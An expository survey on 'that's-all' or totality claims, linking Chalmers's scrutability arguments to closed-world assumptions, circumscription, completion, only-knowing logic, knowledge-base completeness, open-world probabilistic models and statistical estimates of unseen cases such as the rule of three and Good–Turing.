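Leuenberger identifies two requirements for any argument that everything reduces to some base. First, the cases it covers must together include everything, which he calls the exhaustion constraint. Second, reductions must chain, so that if biology reduces to chemistry and physics, and chemistry reduces to physics, then biology should reduce to physics alone. Reductions of truths chain properly, but there are infinitely many truths and no tidy way to divide them into cases. Vocabularies are easier to divide, but their reductions don't chain properly. Showing that the truths in each vocabulary follow from the base also doesn't show that truths using two vocabularies at once do.

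"And" and "or" cause no trouble, since if two truths both follow from the base, so does their conjunction. Sentences about what would have happened are more difficult. Ann touches a stove, her C-fibres fire (these are nerve fibres that serve philosophers as a stock example of the physical basis of pain), she feels pain, and her hand jerks back. Suppose we know what would happen if any one of these were absent. For instance, without the pain, her C-fibres wouldn't be firing and her hand wouldn't jerk. This doesn't tell us what would happen if the pain and the firing came apart, and Leuenberger describes four views that fit the known facts and give different answers:

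| View | Would her hand jerk, given pain but no firing? | Would it jerk, given firing but no pain? |
|---|---|---|
| Dualism on which pain and firing each cause the movement | Yes | Yes |
| Dualism on which only the pain causes it | Yes | No |
| Dualism on which only the firing causes it | No | Yes |
| One form of physicalism | No | No |

It is hard to see how T would single out one of the three dualist views. All three include a firing, a pain and a movement, but they differ about which causes which, so none of them is obviously the smallest.

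Chalmers could say that such sentences are neither true nor false, and he says something like this about "the number two is a set of sets". Leuenberger answers that mixed sentences, such as "all sentient organisms have rights", are everywhere in philosophy, and that it is too easy to defend the claim that all truths are knowable by denying that the hard cases have a truth value. He argues that going family by family doesn't establish the scrutability theses, and that people may have failed to find counterexamples because mixed sentences are so hard to judge. He doesn't claim to have refuted the theses. Rudolf Carnap's older attempt to *define* every term using basic ones has a better chance of meeting both constraints, though Leuenberger thinks it has problems of its own.

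### A truth that nothing else implies

A shorter argument is meant to refute reductionism outright by using the totality fact. Suppose a reductionist claims that every truth follows from the truths of physics and logic, together with the meanings of any other words. "There are no ghosts" follows if "ghost" means something nonphysical and everything is physical. But "everything is physical" doesn't follow from the other truths of physics and logic, since those would still be true if there were a ghost. So "everything is physical" seems to be a truth that the reductionist can't derive.

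The argument works only if each truth has to follow from the *other* truths of physics and logic. That demand is unreasonable, since any basic truth would fail it. For example, if nothing else determines the value of some physical constant, the truth about that value doesn't follow from the rest of physics either. The reductionist can instead count the totality fact as a physical truth, and then it follows trivially from itself. In a world of particles and points of space, it might be ∀x(Px ∨ Sx), "everything is a particle or a point of space", which uses only physical and logical terms.

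This answers the refutation, but it requires physics to include a claim about everything there is. Even if that claim is stated in purely physical words, it isn't only about physical things, since a single ghost would make it false. A reductionist who prefers to keep the claim out of physics can say that every truth follows from physics together with a "that's-all" clause.

### Zombies and shombies

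The simplest form of Chalmers's argument against materialism starts from the premise that P without Q is conceivable, where Q is some truth about consciousness. Chalmers infers that P could have been true without Q, and concludes that materialism is false. But if Q is negative, such as "nobody has a certain kind of experience", this possibility doesn't refute materialism, since a materialist can allow that some *other* world has our physics plus ghostly experiences. Chalmers therefore requires Q to be positive, or else adds T to P and asks whether both could be true without Q. Balog also sets negative truths aside, because the experiences at issue are things people have.

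Brown, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Dualism*, uses T to argue against dualism. He asks the reader to conceive of a "shombie", a creature that is physically just like a person, has nothing nonphysical about it, and is conscious in the way people are. If P, T and Q could all be true together, he argues, consciousness doesn't have to be something extra, and dualism is false. But T may already contain the disputed claim. If T means that our world is a minimal P-world, and experiences count as something one can subtract, then P, T and Q can be true together only if zombies are impossible. To conceive of a shombie, one would then have to conceive that zombies are impossible, which dualists deny. Brown sees a version of this problem and replaces T with the claim that everything in the shombie's world is identical to some physical property. This claim doesn't mention other possible worlds,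 but a dualist will presumably find it inconceivable for experiences. Brown concedes that some people find only zombies conceivable and others only shombies, and he suspects that their answers reflect their theories more than the nature of consciousness.

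## Closed-world assumptions in databases and logic

A database is a list that people write out, unlike a base such as PQTI, which nobody will ever write out in full. A program that answers questions from such a list needs something like T whenever the right answer is "no".

Suppose a database covers three cities, Vancouver, Toronto and Paris, and lists two direct flights:

- Direct(Vancouver, Toronto)
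- Direct(Toronto, Paris)

A traveller asks a booking clerk whether there is a direct flight from Vancouver to Paris. The clerk looks through the list of flights, finds none, and says "no". The list doesn't entail this answer, because both of its lines would still be true if such a flight existed.

Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, turned the clerk's habit into a rule. A ground atom is a basic positive statement that contains names and no variables, such as Direct(Vancouver, Paris). The closed-world assumption adds to a database DB the negation of every ground atom that DB doesn't prove:

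{¬A : A is a ground atom and DB ⊬ A}

Under the closed-world reading, we answer questions by ordinary logic from DB together with these negations, whereas the open-world reading uses DB alone. With three cities, there are nine ground atoms with "Direct", counting flights from a city to itself. DB contains two of them, so the closed-world assumption adds the negations of the other seven.

The closed-world assumption refers to what DB proves, not just what it lists, because a database can also contain rules. Suppose this one includes the rule that one can travel from x to y if there is a direct flight from x to y, or from x to some city from which one can travel to y. Travel(Vancouver, Paris) isn't listed, but it follows from the two flights and this rule, so the assumption doesn't negate it.

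| Question | Open world | Closed world |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a direct flight from Vancouver to Toronto? | Yes | Yes |
| Is there a direct flight from Vancouver to Paris? | Unknown | No |
| Can one travel from Vancouver to Paris? | Yes | Yes |
| Can one travel from Paris to Vancouver? | Unknown | No |
| Which cities have no direct flight to Paris? | None can be named | Vancouver, and Paris itself |

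The closed-world assumption saves a lot of space. In one of Reiter's examples, which has four teachers and three students, four facts about who teaches whom leave eight negative facts to record, and negative facts usually outnumber positive ones by much more. *On Negative Information in Deductive Databases* (Suchenek and Sunderraman 1990) describes a database of orders for parts that, without the assumption, would need a separate denial for every combination of order number, part, supplier, quantity and date that doesn't match a real order.

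A program doesn't have to write out the negations. To find the cities with no direct flight to Paris, it can look up the cities that have one and remove them from the list of all cities. Reiter showed that look-ups and set operations of this kind are enough for every query in his language, as long as the added negations don't cause a contradiction.

The drawback is that the closed-world assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain". If nobody knew whether a certain teacher taught a certain student, leaving that pair out of the table would record the answer as "no".

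### Databases that contain "or"

Suppose a clerk knows only that an airline has announced a direct flight to Paris from either Vancouver or Toronto. The clerk's database then contains only "p or q", where p is Direct(Vancouver, Paris) and q is Direct(Toronto, Paris). Neither p nor q follows from the database, so the closed-world assumption adds both not-p and not-q, which together contradict "p or q".

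Reiter proved that this can't happen in a consistent Horn database. A Horn clause is a statement that, written as alternatives joined by "or", contains at most one positive alternative. Plain facts are Horn clauses, and so are rules such as "if r and s, then p", which is equivalent to "not-r or not-s or p". The statement "p or q" is not a Horn clause because it has two positive alternatives.

Horn databases are safe because the atoms shared by all their models also form a model, where a model is the set of ground atoms true in it. Suppose a database contains the rule "if r and s, then p". If two models both contain r and s, both must also contain p, so the set of atoms they share obeys the rule too. The same reasoning applies to all the models together, so there is a single smallest model, which contains exactly the atoms that the database proves. All the added negations are true in that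 model, so they can't cause a contradiction. "P or q" has no such smallest model, because its models {p} and {q} share no atoms and the empty set isn't a model of it.

Being Horn is enough to keep a consistent database consistent under the closed-world assumption, but it isn't necessary. A database consisting of p and "p or q" isn't Horn, but the assumption adds only not-q, which is consistent with both.

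Jack Minker's generalised closed-world assumption repairs the closed-world assumption for databases that contain "or". It treats an atom as false only if the atom is false in every minimal model, meaning a model that would no longer fit the database if any of its atoms were removed. The minimal models of "p or q" are {p} and {q}. Since p is true in one and q in the other, the assumption treats neither as false. It still treats an unrelated atom, such as Direct(Paris, Vancouver), as false because that atom is false in both models.

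Minker's assumption is weaker than reasoning from the minimal models themselves. The minimal models {p} and {q} both make "not-p or not-q" true, but the assumption adds only negated atoms, and none it can add here implies that statement. Suchenek and Sunderraman note that the assumption matches the minimal models for single atoms and their negations, but not for statements with "or", like this one. In the airline case, the weaker result seems preferable, because an announcement that a flight will leave from one city or the other hardly shows that the airline won't fly from both.

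### A database as a theory

The original list and the seven negations that the closed-world assumption adds to it do not entail that Toronto is the only city with a direct flight to Paris. The negations cover only the three named cities, and an unnamed fourth city might also have a direct flight there.

Reiter (1984), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory*, treats a database as a first-order theory that incorporates three assumptions. Gallaire, Minker and Nicolas, in *Logic and Databases*, write them out as axioms. For the two flights, leaving aside the rule about travel, they are:

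- Domain closure: ∀x(x=Vancouver ∨ x=Toronto ∨ x=Paris).
- Unique names: Vancouver≠Toronto, Vancouver≠Paris, Toronto≠Paris.
- Completion, which expresses the closed-world assumption: ∀x∀y(Direct(x,y) → (x=Vancouver ∧ y=Toronto) ∨ (x=Toronto ∧ y=Paris)).

The theory also includes the two flights themselves and the usual laws of identity.

By the completion axiom, a direct flight from Vancouver to Paris would require either Paris to be Toronto or Vancouver to be Toronto. The unique-names axioms rule out both, so there is no such flight. Without them, "Paris" and "Toronto" could be two names for one city, and the flight would exist. The completion and unique-names axioms also imply that only Toronto has a direct flight to Paris, since the completion axiom covers unnamed cities too. Conclusions such as "every city except Paris has a direct flight to somewhere" also need domain closure, because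 a fourth city without flights would make this one false.

Gallaire and colleagues explain why these axioms have only one model, apart from differences in what the objects are. Domain closure and unique names together fix the number of objects and match each one to a name. The listed flights make the relation "Direct" hold for every listed pair, and the completion axiom rules out all other pairs. So the theory settles every question expressible in the database's language.

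This report calls the completion axiom "predicate closure" and uses the standard term "domain closure". The unique-names axioms serve the same purpose as the statement that the coin, the key and the marble are distinct, and they don't close the domain or any predicate.

These axioms do not include vocabulary closure, and no axiom in the database's own language could provide it. They leave open whether Paris is haunted because none of them contains the word "haunted", just as the list of three objects left open whether the marble was an angel.

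A designer can add a word to the database's vocabulary by creating a new table. Without a table for trains, the database has no answer to whether a train runs from Vancouver to Toronto. Once the designer creates that table and leaves it empty, the closed-world answer is "no", although nobody has recorded anything about trains.

Taken literally, domain closure is also false of almost any real database, since the world contains more than three cities. Gallaire and colleagues describe a way to do without it. In their example, Jean and Paul are full professors, André is an associate professor and Pierre is an assistant professor. Domain closure limits the answer to "Who is not a full professor?" to André and Pierre by excluding everyone else on Earth. The question "Which associate and assistant professors are not full professors?" has the same answer without domain closure, because it covers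 only people of those two ranks.

### Clark's completion

A completion axiom is easy to write for a list of facts but harder to write for rules, because a rule gives conditions under which something is true but not conditions under which it is false. Keith Clark's method collects all the rules with the same conclusion and replaces "if" with "if and only if".

The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* applies this to a light controlled by two switches. Power arrives at the first switch, which sends it along wire 1 if the switch is up and along wire 2 if it is down. The second switch connects the light to wire 1 if it is up and to wire 2 if it is down. The rules for the light are therefore:

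- The light has power if wire 1 is live and switch 2 is up.
- The light has power if wire 2 is live and switch 2 is down.

Suppose the facts are that power arrives, switch 1 is down and switch 2 is up. An electrician would conclude that the light is off, but the rules don't imply this, because they leave room for some further way of powering the light. Clark's completion replaces them with one statement:

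power(light) ↔ (live(wire 1) ∧ up(switch 2)) ∨ (live(wire 2) ∧ down(switch 2))

A statement with no facts or rules for it becomes equivalent to "false". So switch 1 is not up, and wire 1 is dead. Switch 2 is not down either. Neither way of powering the light is available, so the light is off.

Completion can go wrong when rules are circular. The single rule "a if not a" has the completion a ↔ ¬a, which is a contradiction. The pair "a if not b" and "b if not a" yields a ↔ ¬b, which is consistent but doesn't determine which one is true. *Complete Knowledge Assumption* notes that if no rules are circular, the completion is always consistent and gives every atom exactly one truth value.

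Completion can fail to rule out false statements when rules are circular, even if the rules don't contain "not". Suppose the only flights are from Vancouver to Toronto and from Toronto to Vancouver. By the completed rule for travel, one can travel from Vancouver to Paris if and only if one can travel from Toronto to Paris. Both trips should be impossible, but the rule also allows both to be possible. Reiter's original closed-world assumption rules out both trips because the database doesn't prove that either is possible.

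### Circumscription

In a 1981 talk abstract, *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter called the closed-world assumption by far the hardest of his three assumptions to formalise, and wrote that John McCarthy's "circumscription" seemed to capture it.

McCarthy's *Circumscription* introduces the idea with a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a rowing boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Someone suggests using a bridge half a mile upstream. The puzzle neither mentions a bridge nor rules one out. If the puzzler excludes bridges, the next suggestion is a helicopter, and then a winged horse. Someone could also object to the intended solution because the boat might leak.

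Circumscribing a property P means conjecturing that the only things with P are those that must have it, given the facts. Let A(P) be a sentence that states the facts, and let A(Φ) be the same sentence with some other property Φ in place of P. The circumscription of P is the formula

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x(P(x) → Φ(x))

for every Φ that the language can express. Suppose that Φ fits everything the facts require of P, and that everything with Φ also has P. Then, by the formula, everything with P has Φ. So no narrower property than P would fit the facts.

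McCarthy's examples involve toy blocks, but the formula also applies to the flights. Let P(x) mean that x has a direct flight to Paris, and let the only fact be P(Toronto). Let Φ(x) be "x is Toronto". The first condition becomes "Toronto is Toronto", which is true. The second becomes "if x is Toronto, x has a direct flight to Paris", which is also true. The formula then yields ∀x(P(x) → x=Toronto), so only Toronto has a direct flight to Paris.

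Now let the fact be P(Vancouver) ∨ P(Toronto). If Φ is "x is Vancouver", the first condition is true, but the second is true only if Vancouver has the flight. The formula therefore yields "if Vancouver has a direct flight to Paris, no other city does". Choosing Toronto gives the matching statement about Toronto. Together with the original fact, these imply that exactly one city has the flight, either Vancouver or Toronto. Without the second condition, the formula would imply both that only Vancouver could have the flight and that only Toronto could, and the contradiction would return.

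Circumscription also handles the circle of flights. McCarthy shows that if a block is above any block it rests on, and "above" is transitive, then circumscribing "above" leaves only the pairs linked by a chain of resting blocks. Likewise, circumscribing "Travel" leaves only journeys that real flights make possible. Circumscribing "natural number" in "0 is a natural number, and so is the successor of any natural number" yields essentially the principle of mathematical induction, which is thus a kind of that's-all clause for the natural numbers.

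The result depends on which properties one circumscribes. If the puzzler circumscribes everything the puzzle doesn't mention, there won't be a bridge, but there won't be any oars either. McCarthy adds the common-sense rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and then circumscribes the things that prevent it. A lack of oars has to count as one of those things. Such a lack resembles the negative facts that Jago defends, and McCarthy expected some philosophers to object to it. He challenged them to express "besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat" without such entities.

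The result also depends on the choice of words. An earlier draft, *Circumscription* (1979), contains the simplest case. If a language has one basic sentence, p, and no facts are given, then p is false in the minimal model. If the opposite of p is the basic sentence instead, p is true. Suchenek and Sunderraman give a practical example. A firm can record which orders are late or which are on time. If it records nothing, the closed-world assumption implies that every order is on time in the first system and that none is in the second.

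### "All I know"

If a database doesn't contain a flight, a cautious reasoner might conclude only that the flight is *unknown*. Levesque, in *All I Know*, extends a logic of belief so that it can express that a certain proposition is all that someone believes. Halpern and Lakemeyer, in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, set out the semantics. A set W contains the worlds that a person considers possible. The person knows α if α is true in every world in W. The person knows *only* α, written Oα, if

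for every world w, w is in W if and only if α is true in w.

When α itself mentions what the person knows, the same W determines whether that part is true.

In the model with sixteen worlds, someone who knows only that there is a coin and a key considers all four worlds that fit this description possible. Two of them contain an angel, so the person doesn't know whether there is one. But someone who knows at least that there is a coin and a key may have a smaller W and know that there is an angel. The slides *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing* give an everyday example. If all I know is that George's father is a teacher, then I know that someone is a teacher but not who. If I merely know that George's father is a teacher, I may also know who he is.

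The operator can also reproduce default reasoning. Suppose all someone knows is that Tweety is a bird, and that Tweety flies unless they know that she doesn't. If they knew that she doesn't fly, the second part would be true automatically and exclude no worlds. W would then contain every world in which Tweety is a bird, including worlds in which she flies, so they wouldn't know that she doesn't fly, which is a contradiction. They therefore don't know that she doesn't fly, so by the second part she flies in every world in W, and they know that she flies.

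### How these compare with T

Chalmers's 2012 version of T is very close to Reiter's original rule. The closed-world assumption makes a ground atom false if the database doesn't prove it, and T makes a positive sentence false if it doesn't follow a priori from PQI. But T covers many more sentences. "There are at least four things" is positive without being a ground atom, so T can rule out a fourth thing without a separate axiom for domain closure. "There are angels" is also positive, and T makes it false even if the description has no word for angels, whereas the closed-world assumption does so only for kinds that have a table.

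The 2001 version, on which our world is a minimal world that fits the description, corresponds more closely to minimal models. The two versions differ when the description contains "or". In this table, p and q are independent basic facts, like the coin and the key.

| Approach | Given only p | Given only "p or q" |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-world assumption | q is false | Contradiction |
| Minker's generalised assumption | q is false | p and q may both be true |
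| Circumscription of p and q | q is false | Exactly one is true |
| T about positive truths | q is false | T can't be true |
| T about minimal worlds | q is false | Exactly one is true |
| "All I know" | It is unknown whether q | It is unknown which is true, or whether both are |

Krämer's Δ gives the same results here as T about minimal worlds, though it differs from T when one alternative includes the other.

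Minimal models still differ from minimal worlds. When McCarthy compares two models to circumscribe a property, they must contain the same objects and agree on every other property. Suppose a world contains the coin, the key, the marble and an angel, *d*. Circumscribing "angel" means comparing this world with one where *d* still exists but isn't an angel. This shows that nothing is an angel, but leaves open whether there is a fourth thing. T compares the world with one where *d* doesn't exist. McCarthy's earlier "domain circumscription" comes closest to T because it minimises the set of objects. But it too uses models of a particular language, which can't represent kinds of things the language has no word for. McCarthy also notes that minimal models don't always exist. Similarly, no world is minimal among those with infinitely many stars.

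Outstripping was meant to be independent of vocabulary, and for objects it largely is, since adding an angel makes a world bigger in any language. Properties are harder, because whether "late" or "on time" counts as the addition depends on how the firm designed its tables. A philosopher also has to decide whether a coin's glow or its lack of glow is the addition, but can't do so by convention, because T is supposed to be true or false whatever words people use.

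A default, unlike T, can stay in force when new facts overturn its earlier conclusions. If the airline adds a flight from Vancouver to Paris, the clerk updates the list and starts answering "yes", still following the rule "treat what isn't derivable as false". But if someone has asserted T and an angel is then discovered, T was false. A completion axiom is like T, because an unlisted flight makes it false and someone has to rewrite it. McCarthy says that people can treat circumscription as a rule of inference in a puzzle, because by convention nothing is relevant beyond what the text and common sense supply. But a person who met the six travellers at a real river should treat it as a conjecture and might look for a bridge.

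Like T(p), "All I know is α" (Oα) is true or false, but it describes what a person knows. T(p) implies p, but Oα doesn't imply α, because Halpern and Lakemeyer don't require the actual world to be among those the person considers possible. Even if α is true, Oα implies nothing about what else exists. To get from "the flight is unknown" to "there is no such flight", the clerk also needs the premise that they would know of such a flight if it existed.

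This premise also explains the contradiction with "p or q". A clerk who knows only that p or q is true knows neither p nor q. But by the premise, the clerk would know each of them if it were true, so both are false, which contradicts "p or q". So a clerk who knows only that there is a flight to Paris from Vancouver or Toronto can't have complete knowledge of the flights to Paris. The closed-world assumption fails here because it treats the database as complete when its contents show that it isn't.

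## When only part of the world is known to be listed

A clerk's list of flights may be complete for Toronto but incomplete for Paris. Most large collections of data are similarly uneven. Reiter's closed-world assumption produces false denials where the data is incomplete, while the open-world reading never lets a program answer "no" from a list of positive facts. People who build such collections have therefore looked for an approach between the two.

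### Saying which parts are complete

A knowledge base stores short statements with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics". Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, define completeness by comparing a knowledge base K with an ideal one, Kⁱ, which contains every truth of the relevant kind. Let σ be a pattern with a gap in it, such as "Marie Curie advised ___", and let σ(K) be the set of statements in K that fit the pattern. K is complete for σ if

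σ(K) = σ(Kⁱ).

Recall is the number of statements in σ(K) divided by the number in σ(Kⁱ), so a complete list has a recall of 1.

A completeness statement asserts this equation for one pattern. Suppose the knowledge base lists eight people whom Curie advised, and an editor adds that the list is complete. This means that everyone Curie advised is one of the eight, which is predicate closure for a single subject. A program can then conclude that she didn't advise Louis de Broglie. The statement doesn't cover her awards, so the program still has to answer "unknown" when asked about an unlisted award. Planners, the programs that choose actions for robots and software agents, can use local statements of the same kind.

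Editors can also state how many items a complete list would have. If Curie won 37 awards and the knowledge base lists two, its recall for her awards is 2/37, or about 5%. The program can then calculate that 35 awards are missing, although it can't identify them. If the stated number equals the number listed, and everything listed is correct, the list is complete. Sometimes the meaning of a predicate determines the number. People have only one birthplace, so a knowledge base that gives Curie's birthplace is complete in that respect.

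A question with "not" in it may need two completeness statements. For example, "Which Nobel Peace Prize winners are not US citizens?" needs one for the list of winners and one for the lists of their citizenships. The answer may omit someone if the list of winners is incomplete, and it may wrongly include an American if the lists of citizenships are incomplete.

Nobody can write a completeness statement for every subject and predicate, so some systems use a general rule called the partial completeness assumption, which treats a list as complete if it has at least one entry. If the knowledge base names one of Curie's awards, the rule implies that it names them all, but if it names no pets, the rule implies nothing about pets. Razniewski and colleagues report that real knowledge bases often satisfy this rule, but their own small example does not. It lists only Curie's Polish citizenship and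 omits that she was also a citizen of Russia and France, so the rule would imply that she was never a French citizen.

Other clues are statistical. A list that hasn't grown over several editions may be complete, and editors are more likely to have finished the entries of famous people. Researchers have combined such clues to predict whether lists in two large knowledge bases, YAGO and Wikidata, were complete, and checked the predictions against human judgements. The F1 score, which falls when a method misses cases or raises false alarms, was at least 90% for nine of the ten predicates they tested. The exception was marriage, because it is hard to predict whether someone had more spouses than the list shows.

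Some predicates may have no ideal list to compare with. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate was also a hobby of his. Unlike "These are all the members of the United Nations", "These are all his hobbies" can't be clearly true until someone decides what counts as a hobby.

### Models with unknown numbers of objects

Outside the areas known to be complete, completeness statements leave the answer at "unknown", but probabilities can give a more informative one. *Unifying Logic and Probability*, a review article, points out that a database containing only the facts that Bill is William's father and Junior's father would count exactly two children. Without the assumptions of unique names and domain closure, Bill could have any number of children from one upwards, since "William" and "Junior" might be names for the same child. Someone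 who knows how large families usually are can still judge some of these numbers more likely than others.

*BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced a language for writing probability models in which the number of objects is uncertain. A BLOG model describes how to generate possible worlds at random. Number statements determine how many objects of each type to create, and other statements assign properties to them.

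*Introduction to BLOG Syntax* (Milch, 2007) illustrates this with an urn. The recipe first picks the number of balls from a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with a mean of six. It then makes each ball blue or green with equal probability. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, observes its colour, and puts it back. The observed colour is wrong 20% of the time. After several draws, the program can calculate the probability that the urn contains exactly three balls, or that the first two draws produced the same ball.

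Another of Milch's examples is a radar screen, where one question is whether there are aircraft the radar hasn't detected. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how to answer this with a model. Suppose the number of aircraft has a Poisson distribution with a mean of six, each sweep of the radar has an independent 50% chance of detecting each aircraft, and there are no false alarms. The chance that an aircraft goes undetected for four sweeps is (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, so the expected number of undetected aircraft is 6/16 = 0.375. For a Poisson distribution, the probability that there are none is e^(−0.375), or about 69%. After ten sweeps, the probability is over 99%.

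So in this model, the probability that there are no other aircraft rises with the evidence. But the increase depends on the assumption that the radar can detect every aircraft. If an average of one of the six aircraft were invisible to radar, the probability that there are no undetected aircraft could never rise above e^(−1), or 37%, however many sweeps the radar made.

Models of this kind have had practical success. Monitors for the nuclear test ban treaty must find unlisted seismic events from detections of which about 90% are false alarms. The United Nations' automated system missed 27.4% of 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4 in 2009. According to *Unifying Logic and Probability*, a system whose model allows for an unknown number of events missed 11.1%.

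Inference over worlds of different sizes can be slow, and one approach is to let a few generic names stand for all the unlisted objects. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) applies the general rules in a knowledge base to the named objects and these generic names. The number of generic names equals the deepest nesting of "every" and "some" in the rules. With no generic names, the procedure reduces to domain closure.

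BLOG removes domain closure but keeps a form of vocabulary closure. Milch requires every object in every possible world to come from a statement in the model, and each statement creates objects of a declared type. If the radar model has types only for aircraft and blips, it can represent a flock of birds as an aircraft or as a series of false alarms, but not as birds.

### Unlisted facts with small probabilities

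Conversely, *Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (Ceylan, Darwiche and Van den Broeck, 2016) keeps a fixed, finite set of objects but allows unlisted facts about those objects to be true.

Ceylan and colleagues start from databases that programs build by reading the web, where each fact has a probability because the programs make mistakes. These databases ordinarily give every unlisted fact a probability of zero, but many facts are unlisted only because their probabilities were too low to be worth storing. Storing everything is impractical. A table with a probability for every possible pair of siblings among seven billion people would need 196 exabytes, which they put at about 100 times Google's estimated storage capacity.

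Their remedy is to give each unlisted fact a probability somewhere between 0 and a threshold λ, such as the level below which the program discards facts. A question then has a lowest and a highest possible probability. For questions without "not", setting every unlisted fact to 0 gives the lowest probability, which is the closed-world answer, and setting them all to λ gives the highest.

Suppose someone asks whether at least one of 200 unlisted candidates is real, where the candidates are independent and λ is 0.01. If each has the maximum probability, the chance that none is real is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The chance that at least one is real can therefore be as high as

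1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The closed database gives a probability of zero that at least one of them is real. The open one gives an interval from 0 to 0.87, so the probability of the negative existential "none of them is real" is between 0.13 and 1.

The upper limit of 0.87 assumes that the 200 candidates are independent. If they were all real or all unreal together, the chance that at least one is real would be at most 0.01. If no two could be real at once, the chance could be as high as 1, because the small chances would add up. To narrow this wide interval, Ceylan and colleagues suggest limiting the average probability of unlisted facts. If the average over the 200 candidates can't exceed 0.001, the upper limit falls from 0.87 to about 0.18.

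Even wide intervals can distinguish questions that a closed database treats alike. Ceylan and colleagues queried the NELL database on whether the actor Robert Pattinson had worked for the director Catherine Hardwicke, and whether he had worked for any director. Both answers should be "yes", but both had a probability of zero in NELL, as a contradiction would. With λ at 0.3, the upper limits were 0.51 for Hardwicke and 0.82 for any director, while a contradiction stays at zero.

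A probability of zero also prevents learning, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise it. A program that later adds an unlisted fact therefore contradicts its earlier probabilities. *On Constrained Open-World Probabilistic Databases* (2019) calls the closed-world assumption conceptually unreasonable for knowledge bases that programs build automatically.

If there can be infinitely many objects, there can also be infinitely many unlisted candidate facts. If these were independent and each had a probability of 0.01, it would be certain that infinitely many of them were true. *Probabilistic Databases with an Infinite Open-World Assumption* (2018) avoids this by making the probabilities shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. In one example, each unlisted pair of a letter and a number i has a probability of 1/2ⁱ. The list doesn't determine how fast the probabilities shrink, so someone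 has to choose.

### The rule of three

One source for the numbers in these models, such as λ or the radar's detection rate, is a record of a search that found nothing.

Suppose a factory tests 300 bolts and none is cracked. If each bolt has an independent chance p of being cracked, the probability of 300 good bolts in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this record, set the probability to 5%:

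(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 300 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/300, or 1%. The upper limit after n clean trials is about 3/n, which is why statisticians call this the rule of three.

The limit's "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above 1%, a run of 300 tests would have turned up at least one cracked bolt more than 95% of the time. It doesn't follow that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, since that also depends on how likely various rates were before the tests.

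The rule assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure, that the trials are independent, and that the test never misses a crack. If the test misses half the cracks, 300 clean tests put an upper bound of about 2% on the true rate. The rule also applies to future bolts only if the factory keeps making them the same way. A new steel supplier could make the old record irrelevant.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the rule can't show that the rate is exactly zero. At a rate of 1%, the next 100 bolts have a 63% chance of including a cracked one. To bound the rate at one in a million, the factory would need about three million clean tests. But if it made only 300 bolts and a perfect test found no cracks in any of them, it can conclude that none is cracked. That conclusion depends on the premise that these are all the bolts (domain closure), which the tests can't show.

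### Types that have appeared only once

The rule of three requires someone to know what to look for. A naturalist who wants to know whether a list of moth species is complete has a harder problem, because the missing species are by definition ones that nobody has recorded there. The Good–Turing estimate uses the species seen only once. If the naturalist has caught 1,000 moths and 12 species have appeared exactly once, the estimated chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is

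12/1,000 = 1.2%.

The reason is that a moth picked at random from the 1,000 is like a new catch after the other 999. Its species is missing from those 999 if it is the only one of its species in the sample, which is true of 12 of the 1,000 moths. So about 1.2% of new catches should be new species.

In symbols, let pᵢ be the proportion of moths that belong to species i. The expected number of species that appear exactly once in n catches is the sum of n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all species. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly the chance that the nth catch is a new species. The derivation assumes that the catches are independent and come from an unchanging population, but it assumes nothing about how many species there are or how common each one is. Catches from a trap that attracts only some species give no information about the others.

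The estimate is about the next catch and doesn't show how many species are missing. The unseen 1.2% could be a dozen species that each make up 0.1% of all moths, or 12,000 species that each make up one moth in a million. If no species has appeared exactly once, the estimate is zero, but some species could still be too rare to have turned up.

Some researchers nevertheless use the estimate to calculate how many entries a knowledge base is missing. Razniewski and colleagues describe a formula that divides the number of known entries by 1 − f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of entries seen exactly once among n observations. If the naturalist has recorded 150 species, the estimated total is 150/0.988, or about 152. But the same catches are compatible with 12,000 missing species. The formula in effect assumes that the missing species are about as common as the recorded ones. This is doubtful, since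 rare species are the easiest to miss.

In tests on Wikidata, estimators of this kind converged on the true total for five of eight classes of things. They treated each edit as a random draw from the world, but contributors don't edit at random. A contributor who adds many new entries at once can make a list look far less complete than it is, because each of those entries has appeared only once. One remedy is to limit the number of new entries counted from any one contributor.

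Biologists face a similar requirement when they estimate how many fish live in a pond. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. If they marked seven fish and 40% of the second catch has marks, the pond probably contains about 7/0.4, or 17 or 18 fish. The second catch has to come from the pond. If the biologists took it from a bucket of marked fish, every fish would have a mark, and they would conclude that the pond had no unmarked fish. Likewise, nobody can show that a knowledge base is complete by repeatedly sampling it.

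### The catch-all hypothesis

These methods assume that the reasoner broadly understands how the observations arise. A list of hypotheses can also be incomplete, and what it leaves out is harder to measure.

In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) describe a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. The inspector considers two hypotheses. If the kitchen takes the required precautions, each dish has a 1% chance of infection, and if it doesn't, each has a 20% chance. All five tests are positive, which has a probability of 0.01⁵ (one in ten billion) if the kitchen is careful and 0.2⁵ (0.00032) if it is careless.

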